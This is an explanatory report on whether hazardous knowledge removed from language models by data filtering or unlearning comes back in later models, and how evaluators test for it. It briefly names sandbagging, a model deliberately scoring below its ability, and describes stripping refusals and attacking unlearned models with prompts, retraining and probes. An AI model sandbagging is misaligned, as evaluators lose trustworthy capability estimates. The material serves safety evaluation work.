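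Developers rarely have a perfectly filtered model for a student to imitate, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary unlearning. They suppressed the unwanted knowledge with each of three standard methods, then distilled each resulting model into a student that started with random parameters. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. However, this approach requires a good teacher. One unlearning method left its teacher with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it should have kept and 6.8% on the arithmetic it should have lost, and its student was less robust than the others.

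Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters are

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where N is random noise, β sets its strength and α sets how much of the old model to replace. A higher α made the removal more robust but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result matched perfect filtering for 60% to 80% of the computation. On WMDP, with a published model of 2 billion parameters, the method also slowed relearning, but the model lost 4.88% on MMLU on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that they had repaired it too briefly, with text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

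Their students started from random parameters, a condition in which Cloud and colleagues had found no subliminal transfer, so the two sets of results are compatible. When a developer distils its smaller models from larger ones, the effect depends mostly on the teacher. A teacher trained on unfiltered data can pass on knowledge that the student's own training data lacked. If the teacher has undergone unlearning, the student may not acquire the knowledge that was suppressed.

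### A changed recipe

Sometimes a developer's own decision brings the knowledge back. Strict filtering also removes some harmless scientific knowledge from a model. When Rathi and Radford varied their filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all pretraining tokens, the models that lost more medical knowledge also lost more knowledge of biology. A developer whose customers include scientists therefore has a reason to relax the filter for the next model, which would improve its biology score but also restore some of the removed knowledge. The developer could record this as a change to one threshold, without describing it as a reversal.

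A new model can also acquire hazardous knowledge from new data sources. Anthropic states that its web crawler does not open pages that need a password or a sign-in, but its training data also includes private datasets. If a developer acquired an archive of scientific papers, it would add text that its crawler had never reached and its filter had never screened. A developer could also repeat scientific text during training to improve a model's knowledge of science, which would also repeat any hazardous documents in that text that the filter had missed.

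Post-training is a more direct route. A developer can include practice on hacking tasks that it left out of the previous model, and the model branches that Roland and colleagues propose would add a sensitive subject on purpose. The experiments establish the trade-off, but it is an inference that this would lead a developer to relax the filter for a commercial model. The developer would know about such a change and could record it, unlike a document that its filter missed.

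### Working it out from permitted knowledge

A model may also derive some of the removed knowledge from what the developer left in. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a toy example. In it, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals, and anyone can use them to define a tiger again. Removing those concepts as well would damage what the model can do with zebras.

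As a model gets better at reasoning, it can combine more of these parts without help. Even a perfect filter would not prevent this, because nothing hazardous enters at any stage of training. Shumailov and colleagues add that a developer can hardly foresee which conclusions a given set of harmless facts will support.

The paper offers an argument but no experiment, and its toy example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A model can work out what a tiger is from a definition, but much of experimental science can't be derived from textbook principles. Researchers had to measure it, and a model without the measurements can at best guess. The argument is therefore stronger for skills such as finding flaws in software, which depend largely on a general ability to read code, than for specific laboratory results. Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5's cyber scores likely came from general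 gains fits that pattern, but it is a developer's judgement.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the filtered protein models of Maiwald and colleagues. The larger models did better on viral mutations, which may reflect what they had learned from other proteins. Rathi and Radford similarly point out that some training text improves a removed ability without containing any of the removed knowledge, so a classifier that detects the subject matter will leave that text in.

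### Reading it when the question comes

The last route bypasses training altogether. A user can paste a document into the prompt, or the model can find one with a search tool, and then work from it. Language models can learn a task from a description or from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues use the word ununlearning for the return of removed knowledge by this means. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the removed material, their claim is that

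M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same answers on the removed material as the original model gave without that prompt. The claim covers even exact unlearning, the most complete removal possible, which leaves a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the material. Such a model can still use information it reads in a prompt.

They conclude that developers need to filter a model's inputs and outputs during use, however thorough the removal was. They do not expect these filters to catch everything either, since whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Teaching the model that a subject is forbidden also has drawbacks, because the developer has to foresee the harmful uses and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

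How well a model can use hazardous information from a document it is given depends on the model and the document. EleutherAI's filtered models did well on questions about hazardous papers once they had the abstracts, which is evidence that this works for simple questions. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot solve every task perfectly from a description. Working from a long laboratory procedure would be harder for a model than answering a question about an abstract, and the user still has to find the right document.

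A successor can improve a great deal here without storing any new knowledge. If it can hold more text in its prompt, search more persistently and combine what it finds, it can answer questions that its predecessor could not answer with the same search engine. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in areas that include computer use and long-horizon knowledge work, meaning office and research tasks with many steps. Both are useful for finding and applying documents about a hazardous subject, though neither is such a subject itself.

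A test that gives the model questions but no documents or tools examines only its weights (parameters), so it would miss any knowledge the model gets from documents or tools. It could also miss knowledge that the model has to work out, particularly if the model must pick an option without reasoning first. Missed documents, user conversations, synthetic text and changed training recipes all alter the weights, so a good test of the weights can in principle detect their effects, but it can't identify which of them was responsible. The result also applies only to the model without tools, and the developer may later connect the same model to a search engine.

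## What goes into a test that is repeated on every new model?

The tests a developer can run on each new model range in effort from a single pass over some text to tests that need experts or volunteers. The more demanding tests come closer to how someone would use the model, but their results also depend on many skills the developer never meant to remove.

### From held-out documents to human trials

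The cheapest test measures how well a model predicts documents it has not trained on. Testers set aside papers on the removed domain and record the probability that the model gives to each token in turn:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better prediction. Testers don't have to write questions or grade answers, and refusals don't affect the result because the model generates no text. Rathi and Radford based their estimates of the compute slowdown on this kind of measure. A model that has improved at scientific English will also have a lower loss, so testers should also measure the loss on harmless papers in the same style. If the successor splits text into tokens differently, they also have to average over characters instead of tokens to make the two models' losses comparable.

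Multiple-choice questions take more work to write but little to rerun, since the model only picks an option and software scores the result. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the questions that EleutherAI and Anthropic later used to test their filters. They argue that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The questions therefore measure stored knowledge fairly directly and reasoning much less.

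Test-taking skill still affects scores, so EleutherAI set aside the 405 WMDP-Bio questions that other models could answer from the options alone. But its strictest filter lowered the score on those questions from 73% to 49%, a much larger drop than on the rest. Many of them must therefore test knowledge too, perhaps because a model that knows the subject can recognise the one true statement among the options. Discarding them reduces the effect of test-taking skill but also loses some evidence of knowledge, so it is better to report scores for both groups.

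Practice with the multiple-choice format matters less. When EleutherAI trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, each gained about two points on the stricter questions.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, including practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. Anthropic reports that human experts score 0.221 out of 1 on average. The test is about as easy to rerun as WMDP. But 172 of its 279 questions require images, so a successor could improve by getting better at reading photographs, without learning any virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for the text-only questions, on which experts scored 21.1%. Testers who report that subset separately can distinguish gains in virology knowledge from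 gains in reading images, but with 107 questions the standard error is about four points, so small changes would not be detectable.

Long tasks with many steps take much more computing. Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on a test in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. Each attempt may take up to 24 hours on an H100 chip and use two million tokens. With eight attempts under each of five conditions, testing one model can take up to 960 chip-hours.

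A long task requires planning, programming and data analysis as well as knowledge. The Dyno test partly separates knowledge from these skills. In one condition the model has only its own knowledge and reasoning, while in others it also receives a protein language model or data to train one. If a successor improves only when it has the data, better data analysis is a more likely explanation than new biological knowledge.

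Failure on a long task is also hard to interpret. Anthropic had models run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a close relative. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Claude Opus 5 failed in both of its attempts, and Anthropic attributed this to the model endlessly checking its own work, not to ignorance of biology. If a filtered model failed this way, the result would be weak evidence that the filter had worked.

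In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, follow up on weak answers and judge how useful its help would be. Trials with human participants compare people who have the model with people who do not. Both methods are closer to real misuse than a list of questions is, but their results also depend on how skilled and persistent the people are. Both are hard to repeat exactly, because participants learn from the first round and a new group may differ from the old one. Anthropic did neither for Opus 5, describing such work as resource-intensive and judging that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. Developers may therefore have only automated tests for routine comparisons between versions.

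### Choosing the questions

Public tests cannot contain the most dangerous information, so Li and colleagues wrote questions around it. These cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous step, neighbouring topics, and single components of a larger whole. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The researchers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the private ones.

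To check for returned knowledge, a developer also needs questions from a control domain and from closely related subjects that it meant to keep. The related subjects show whether the boundary between removed and retained knowledge has moved. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a model of 7 billion parameters, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model retained its knowledge of college biology, but its score in introductory virology dropped sharply. The overall MMLU score barely reflected the virology drop because virology is only one of its 57 subjects.

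Researchers disagree about where hazardous biology ends and harmless biology begins. Li and colleagues treated virology as a related subject that unlearning should have left intact. EleutherAI left virology out of its set of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with WMDP-Bio, and used high-school and college biology instead. Either choice is defensible, but a developer has to make it before testing the next model. Otherwise it could interpret a higher virology score as the recovery of harmless knowledge or as a sign that hazardous knowledge has returned, whichever suited it.

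A large question bank may contain few questions about the removed domain. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, uses 3,773 questions on biology and chemistry. It classifies only 304 of them as dealing with specific hazards, and 265 of those are about chemistry. The rest of the bank covers ordinary science that someone would need first. Commercial models ranked very similarly on the full bank and on the 304 questions, but the overall score could obscure a return of removed knowledge. If a successor rose from 30% to 80% on the 304 questions and stayed level on the others, its overall score would rise by only four points.

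The questions should also come from different material than the filter did. EleutherAI built its list of suspicious terms from papers that Li and colleagues had collected and used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The low scores therefore show that the filter works on the literature it was built to recognise, but they are weaker evidence that it works on later hazardous papers that use new vocabulary. A developer could test for this by adding questions from papers newer than the filter, though it would then have to test the predecessor on them too.

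### Keeping the questions out of training data

If the test questions enter a successor's training data, the model can memorise the answers without learning the subject, and testers may wrongly report that the hazardous knowledge has returned. Contamination can also make a filter look more effective than it is. A filter that catches hazardous papers would probably also catch web pages that reproduce WMDP questions, so the unfiltered twin might train on the answers while the filtered model does not. This would widen the gap between their scores.

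Developers can search their training data for the test questions. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes a common method, which looks for runs of 13 words that appear in both a training document and a test. The method misses paraphrases and translations.

Test writers can make the search easier by attaching a unique sequence of characters, often called a canary, to the questions. Developers can exclude any document that contains the canary, and a model that reproduces it has very likely trained on a copy. Every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, has one. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method depends on developers knowing about the canary and acting on it. Carelessness is a likelier problem here than deliberate cheating, which is less of a worry than with ordinary tests because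 a developer that has removed hazardous knowledge wants a low score. People also copy questions without their canaries, and EleutherAI's paper prints several WMDP-Bio questions with their answers.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which introduces a test for discrimination by AI agents, gives a procedure for recognising a marker that a model reproduces imperfectly. It compares the marker with every stretch of the model's output of the same length:

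similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string)

A copy of the benchmark's 28-character marker with two wrong characters would score 0.93. The maintainers put the same marker in their public files and on every private question. They reason that if a model reproduces the marker even though its developer never had access to the public files, the private questions must have leaked. But few developers that crawl the web could be sure they never collected the public files, so separate markers for the public files and private questions would be more informative. A model's failure to produce the marker also proves little, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite a random string on it.

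Other methods look for statistical signs that a model was trained on the questions. A model tends to memorise the order of questions in a published file, so testers can check whether it assigns that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes having a language model rephrase the questions with a slight statistical pattern in its word choice, then checking whether a suspect model has picked up the pattern. Copied questions keep this pattern even if someone deletes the marker. Rephrasing did not spoil the test in the paper's experiments, where several Llama 3 models scored about the same on reworded school science questions as on the originals.

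Unpublished questions offer better protection. The sequences in the Dyno tests have never been public, so Anthropic is highly confident that its models did not train on them. But the protection weakens with use. An outside tester who sends private questions to a commercial model reveals them to its developer, and they could enter the next model's training data if the developer trains on conversations. Private tests are also hard for outsiders to examine, which was one reason Li and colleagues published theirs. A developer can use both kinds and compare the results. If a successor improves on the public questions but not on equally difficult private ones, contamination is the most likely explanation.

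Held-out documents also go out of date. A paper that was outside the predecessor's training data may be in the successor's, so testers have to check their documents again for every model.

### When a test stops being informative

If testers keep the same questions, tools and scoring, any change in the score comes from the model or from chance. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on known biological weapons, it reused the earlier versions of its tests and changed only what was needed to keep the tools and infrastructure working. But models improve, and a fixed test eventually reaches saturation, when models score too high for the test to distinguish them. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, for this reason. The 75 public cyber questions that Jin and colleagues used were saturated from the start. All three models they tested scored above 98%, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model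 from 2023.

After a successful removal, scores on the control test may well reach their ceiling before scores on the test of the removed domain. Suppose a filtered predecessor scores 30% on hazardous questions and 95% on control questions, and its successor scores 38% and 96%. The control score had almost no room to rise, so its small gain cannot rule out a large improvement in general ability. A developer should choose control questions that are about as hard for the unfiltered twin as the hazardous ones, and replace them before they become too easy.

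A test can also stop being useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities but remain useful for comparing models. Anthropic once used a set of AI research tasks to rule out such capabilities, because a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so the set no longer provides evidence that a model falls short of Anthropic's capability threshold. Anthropic still publishes some of the results to compare models. Similarly, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the VCT, which is far above the expert average that Anthropic uses as its mark of notable capability but leaves plenty of room to measure further gains.

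Some scoring methods delay saturation. Of its older research tasks, Anthropic still reports mainly those without a maximum score, such as speeding up a program, which is scored by how many times faster the program runs. ExploitBench, one of its cyber tests, gives credit for up to 16 steps towards a working exploit. Claude Sonnet 5 never produced a working exploit but averaged 4.18 steps, progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. Partial credit is particularly useful after knowledge has been removed, when most models would otherwise score close to zero.

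Changing the metric can also help. In another test with Dyno, models analyse a set of RNA sequences and design new ones. Anthropic had previously reported how well a model predicted the properties of all the sequences and the score of its best design. For Opus 5, it added the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all designs, because these separated its recent models better. It continued to use the old metrics for its capability benchmarks.

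This is a reasonable way to keep a test useful, but with eight attempts per model, some metrics will separate two models by chance. A developer that searches for the metric with the widest gap is likely to pick one of these, and the gap may shrink when the developer tests the next model. To support a claim that removed knowledge has returned, the developer should choose the metric using older models and then apply it unchanged to the successor.

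### Linking an old test to a new one

The simplest remedy is to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one generation. Anthropic did this when it added a harder version of a task in which models speed up the training of a language model. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 achieved nearly the same speedup on the easy version (69.61 and 68.54 times) but different speedups on the hard version (8.36 and 14.19 times). Anthropic gives no score on the hard version for Claude Opus 4.7, so the new series begins with Mythos 5.

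Testing the older models again would fill such gaps. For a removal check, the most important models to retest are the predecessor and the unfiltered twin, so the developer has to keep both, along with the software that ran the original tests. Retesting takes few resources for multiple-choice questions but many for a task that takes 24 hours per attempt.

When the predecessor can't be retested, testers can keep some of the old questions in the new test. Suppose they replace half of a 400-question test. The predecessor scored 40% on the old version, and the successor scores 45% on the new one. If both models scored 40% on the 200 shared questions, the successor must have scored 50% on the new ones. The rise is then probably due to easier questions, although the new questions might instead cover a topic that only the successor has learned. Testing the predecessor on the new questions would show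 which explanation is correct.

The same method can be made more precise with item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. Jin and colleagues calculate the probability that a model answers a four-option question correctly as

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of success. The difficulties come from the results of the models tested, so a new question bank has its own scale. To link the scales, Jin and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of anchor questions in every version. They have tried this only on synthetic data, because they have not yet renewed their bank.

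Removing knowledge complicates the method because the formula assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's answers. A filtered model may solve hard biochemistry problems and still fail easy questions in the removed domain. Testers therefore need a separate ability estimate for each domain, with anchors from that domain. The anchors are also the oldest questions in the test, so they are the most likely to have leaked. If a successor has memorised them, the method will overestimate both the successor's ability and the difficulty of the new questions.

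Anthropic links entire tests in a similar way. Its general capability index, adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130. Opus 5 scored 162.1 based on 40 tests and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 based on 67, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic recalculates every model's score whenever it adds new results, so the published scores shift slightly between reports. Anyone who uses such an index to estimate general improvement should take both models' scores from the same report.

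A test can change while keeping its name. Li and colleagues announced WMDP with 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a study of unlearning, lists 3,668. Before comparing a new model's WMDP score with an older published one, a developer has to find out which questions both models answered.

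## How do testers tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0 on a set of long-form biology questions on which human experts score about 20%. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model scored 0 because it refused to answer. The score was therefore not evidence that OpenAI's filtering of hazardous biology from the pretraining data had worked. After further training that removed the refusals and strengthened its biology, the model scored above the experts.

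A model can score low even if it has the knowledge. Unlearning may have masked the knowledge, the testers may have failed to bring it out, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability. Testers need a separate check for each cause.

### Refusal

If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, then

observed score = (1 − r) × a

where r is the share of questions the model refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a predecessor refuses nothing and scores 30%. Its successor answers 50% correctly when it answers at all, but refuses 44% of the questions, so it scores 28%. The knowledge has returned although the score has fallen.

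Testers avoid mistaking a refusal for missing knowledge by using a helpful-only model, which is one that doesn't refuse unsafe requests. A developer often has to make this model specially. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so no earlier version without refusals exists. OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. Bowen and colleagues saw much the same with Llama 3 models, which kept their accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions after similar treatment.

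The label "helpful-only" doesn't show how often a model still refuses. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described some models as tested "without guardrails" although they still refused requests, and that Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version without specifying how often it refused. Testers should publish the refusal rate next to the score.

Bowen and colleagues want developers to report results from both before and after adding safeguards. The results without safeguards estimate what an attacker could get from the model after breaking or bypassing them, and the results with safeguards show whether they block dangerous requests. A model with dangerous abilities that refuses reliably may be safe to offer through a controlled interface, but its developer should not publish the weights. A model that complies with every request but has no dangerous abilities may be safe for now, though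 its developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable one.

That last case matters after a removal because a developer may tolerate weak safeguards on a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. If the next model has the same safeguards and the knowledge has returned, the weakness becomes serious. Testers can tell that the knowledge is back only from the helpful-only score.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies, few had published results for both the version of a model with safeguards and the version with few refusals. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, and Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only the version with few refusals. Outside testers mostly had access only to released versions.

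Using multiple-choice questions can reduce the problem. Bowen and colleagues found that released models almost never refused WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. A multiple-choice test can therefore give a useful lower bound on a released model's knowledge, but an open-ended test may mostly measure how often the model refuses.

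### Which snapshot did the testers use?

A model also changes during training, so developers test snapshots, which are copies saved at different points. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities, then bases its final judgement on the version it intends to release and the trend leading up to it. The results in its Opus 5 system card come from the final snapshot with safeguards, unless otherwise noted. Comparing two models therefore requires checking which snapshot each result came from and whether it had safeguards. OpenAI ran its gpt-oss study on a near-final snapshot and warns that the scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

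Testers can compare snapshots of a model saved at different points in training to help explain a low score. If the model's score on the removed domain drops late in training while its general science score stays level, refusal or masking is a likely explanation, because post-training would not normally erase a single subject.

A developer could also report the highest score from any snapshot. This lowers the risk of overlooking an ability when testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but it biases comparisons between models. Suppose five snapshots have the same true ability, and each score has an independent standard error of four points. The highest score will on average be between four and five points too high. A successor tested at five snapshots would then seem to have improved on an equally able predecessor tested once. The developer can avoid most of this bias by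 testing both models at the same number of snapshots, or by comparing only the final ones.

### The relearning test

Removing refusals does not necessarily bring back knowledge that unlearning has suppressed. Earlier relearning tests counted how many training steps a model needed to answer well again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected that this count has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. If the training material overlaps with the test, the training may also teach the model the answers.

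They defined removal strictly. Take a question that nobody could settle by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ the weights of the trained model and U the unlearning method, the method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. At zero, nobody could tell from the weights which year was correct. Testers cannot calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to estimate it:

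1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into five groups of 157 questions.
4. Train the unlearned model on four groups, with the correct answers.
5. Test it on the fifth.

The four groups used for training do not contain the answers to the fifth. If the model now answers the fifth group well, it must have kept those answers in its weights, and the training only stopped it from suppressing them.

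Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same training as the unlearned model, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tried on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so most of the knowledge had survived. They counted only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. The ratio includes correct guesses. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had regained about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

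Unlearning seemed more thorough when the researchers had added the facts by fine-tuning. For invented birthdays, the ratio stayed below 35% with two of the methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so there was probably little left to recover. Studies that test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

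A model may still contain knowledge that retraining fails to recover. If each fact is hidden in a different place, training on some facts might not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation with a model that hid some birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. This is encouraging evidence that retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, but the model was artificial.

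The method also needs independent facts, which are hard to find in a single scientific field. Deeb and Roger had to remove overlapping questions from WMDP before they could use it. They see no good way to apply the test to a skill such as coding, because practice on some tasks improves performance on others. The same problem would arise with many cyberattack skills.

The test can also help with a successor that never underwent unlearning. A developer could train both the successor and its filtered predecessor on the same facts from the removed domain, then test both on independent facts from that domain. If only the successor improves sharply, it probably already had knowledge that the first test missed. Without the predecessor as a control, the developer could mistake improvement from practice with the question format for recovered knowledge.

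### How unlearning hides what it leaves behind

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked inside unlearned models to find out why knowledge comes back so easily. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to an answer:

contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability the model gives the answer. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most cases they shrank less than the negative contributions grew. Unlearning left the neurons that encoded the fact largely intact and trained other neurons to counteract them.

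Further training can raise an unlearned model's accuracy on the facts it was meant to lose. Yang and colleagues made a Llama 3.2 model unlearn facts about celebrities until its accuracy on them was 0%, then retrained it on a tenth of those facts. With six existing unlearning methods, accuracy on the remaining facts rose to between 18% and 68%. Training on 1,000 harmless instructions raised it to between 14% and 33%, and to as much as 64% in a Qwen model. The lower figures are weak evidence that the knowledge survived, since the researchers appear to treat 33% as the level of random answers, and a model that started guessing again would also rise from 0%. The higher figures suggest that a developer could bring back removed knowledge by updating an unlearned model with ordinary data that contains no hazardous text.

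Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, showed mathematically that a model's output can conceal a fact completely. A language model's last layer turns its internal state R into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W R + b

The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores. If moving R in some direction v adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities stay the same, so a fact encoded along v does not affect the output. Someone with access to R could still read that fact.

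Researchers looked for hidden knowledge by training a new output layer, called a probe, on the internal states at each level of the model. They trained the probe on 80% of the questions and answers the model was meant to forget and tested it on the rest. On the WMDP biology questions, three unlearning methods had cut the score of the model's own answers to almost zero, yet the probes still recovered substantial content. A fourth method, RMU, had looked good in earlier work with simpler probes that only chose between options, but it did much worse when the probe could write out an answer.

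Probes can learn from their own training data, which is also a weakness of early relearning tests. One test had 400 questions about only 20 invented authors, so a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. Running the same probe on a model that had never learned the facts would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its training data.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also retrained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten news articles. After unlearning with a method designed to resist relearning, the score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 0 to 41.3, compared with 56.3 before unlearning. With their own method, which trains the model against the probes, the score rose only to 26.8. They call this a 61% reduction, but going from 41.3 to 26.8 is a reduction of about 35%.

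Testers without access to the weights can try to extract the knowledge with prompts. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) tried several attacks on five unlearning methods and compared the methods by the highest accuracy any attack achieved. On a Llama 3 model, RMU and another method, SimNPO, looked about equally good when the WMDP biology questions were asked directly, with scores of 25.0% and 26.1%. Under the most effective attack, the RMU model scored 28.1% and the SimNPO model 60.1%, not far below the original model's 69.1%.

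RMU also lowered the model's MMLU score from 60% to 40%, and its score on 100 safe questions close to the removed subject from 100% to 26%. The attacks may have failed partly because the model had lost much of its general knowledge of biology. On a second model, Zephyr, RMU preserved the MMLU score much better, and the best attack reached 36.4%.

These results also show why testers should combine methods, since a model that withstands prompts may still have the knowledge. RMU resisted prompts best in the biology tests of Diamant and colleagues, but Deeb and Roger used retraining to recover most of what it had suppressed, and Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal with probes.

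### BioRiskEval and a filtered genome model

A filtered model may still encode more than its output shows, even though filtering should leave no hidden knowledge to uncover. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BioRiskEval, a set of three tests for models trained on biological sequences. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral genomes, ranks the effects of mutations and predicts how severe different influenza strains are in mice. The researchers applied them to a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data.

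Further training recovered some of the missing ability. After 2,000 training steps, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164. This was close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But ESM 2 is a different kind of model, so it is a much weaker comparison than an unfiltered version of the same model would be.

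Wei and colleagues also trained Evo 2 on groups of related viruses while holding one back. When they held back a single species, it took the model at most 50 training steps, or less than an hour on one chip, to predict that species as well as it predicted harmless sequences. Recovery was much harder when they held back a whole genus, the next larger group. In one virus family, 1,000 steps improved the prediction score by about 20%, but it was still worse than the score for harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps produced no significant improvement.

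A model's quick recovery of knowledge about a species does not show hidden knowledge by Deeb and Roger's standard, because species within a genus resemble each other closely and training on some of them teaches a lot about the others. The quick recovery does show that someone restoring the knowledge would not need every sequence that the filter removed.

The probing results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, because probing leaves the model unchanged. Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's internal states for 5,600 mutations with known effects and tested it on about 148,500 others. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.159, nearly as high as after 2,000 steps of further training. For influenza severity, they trained a probe on 37 examples and tested it on 332. The best correlation was 0.46.

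They also ran the same probes on Llama 3.1, a text model with no training on DNA sequences. Evo 2's correlations were 52.8% higher for mutations and 77% higher for severity, which puts Llama's at about 0.10 and 0.26. More than half of each correlation therefore required no training on genomes, presumably because the probes learned from the labelled examples, and only the rest is evidence of what Evo 2 knew.

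Even that remainder might not come from text the filter missed, because Evo 2 learned from many other genomes and some of that knowledge probably applies to viruses. Wei and colleagues tested only one filtered model, and the recovered ability was modest. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use.

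### Weak elicitation

A helpful-only model can also score low because testers prompt it badly, give it no tools or let it try only once. To avoid this, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss simulated a capable attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals. They then used reinforcement learning to make one version, which had a web browser, as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at cyber tasks.

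They compared the biology version of gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of OpenAI o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which is consistent with its model card's finding that gpt-oss also stayed below that level.

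Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to browser use and the removal of refusals, so testers should report scores both with and without browsing.

Cyber training barely helped, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, rather than from gaps specific to hacking.

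The study provides less evidence about OpenAI's filter. For gpt-oss, the company reused GPT-4o's filter and also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction in its biology data. After the same training against refusals, the two models performed about equally well in biology. The reduction had apparently made little difference, but o4-mini is not an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reused filter.

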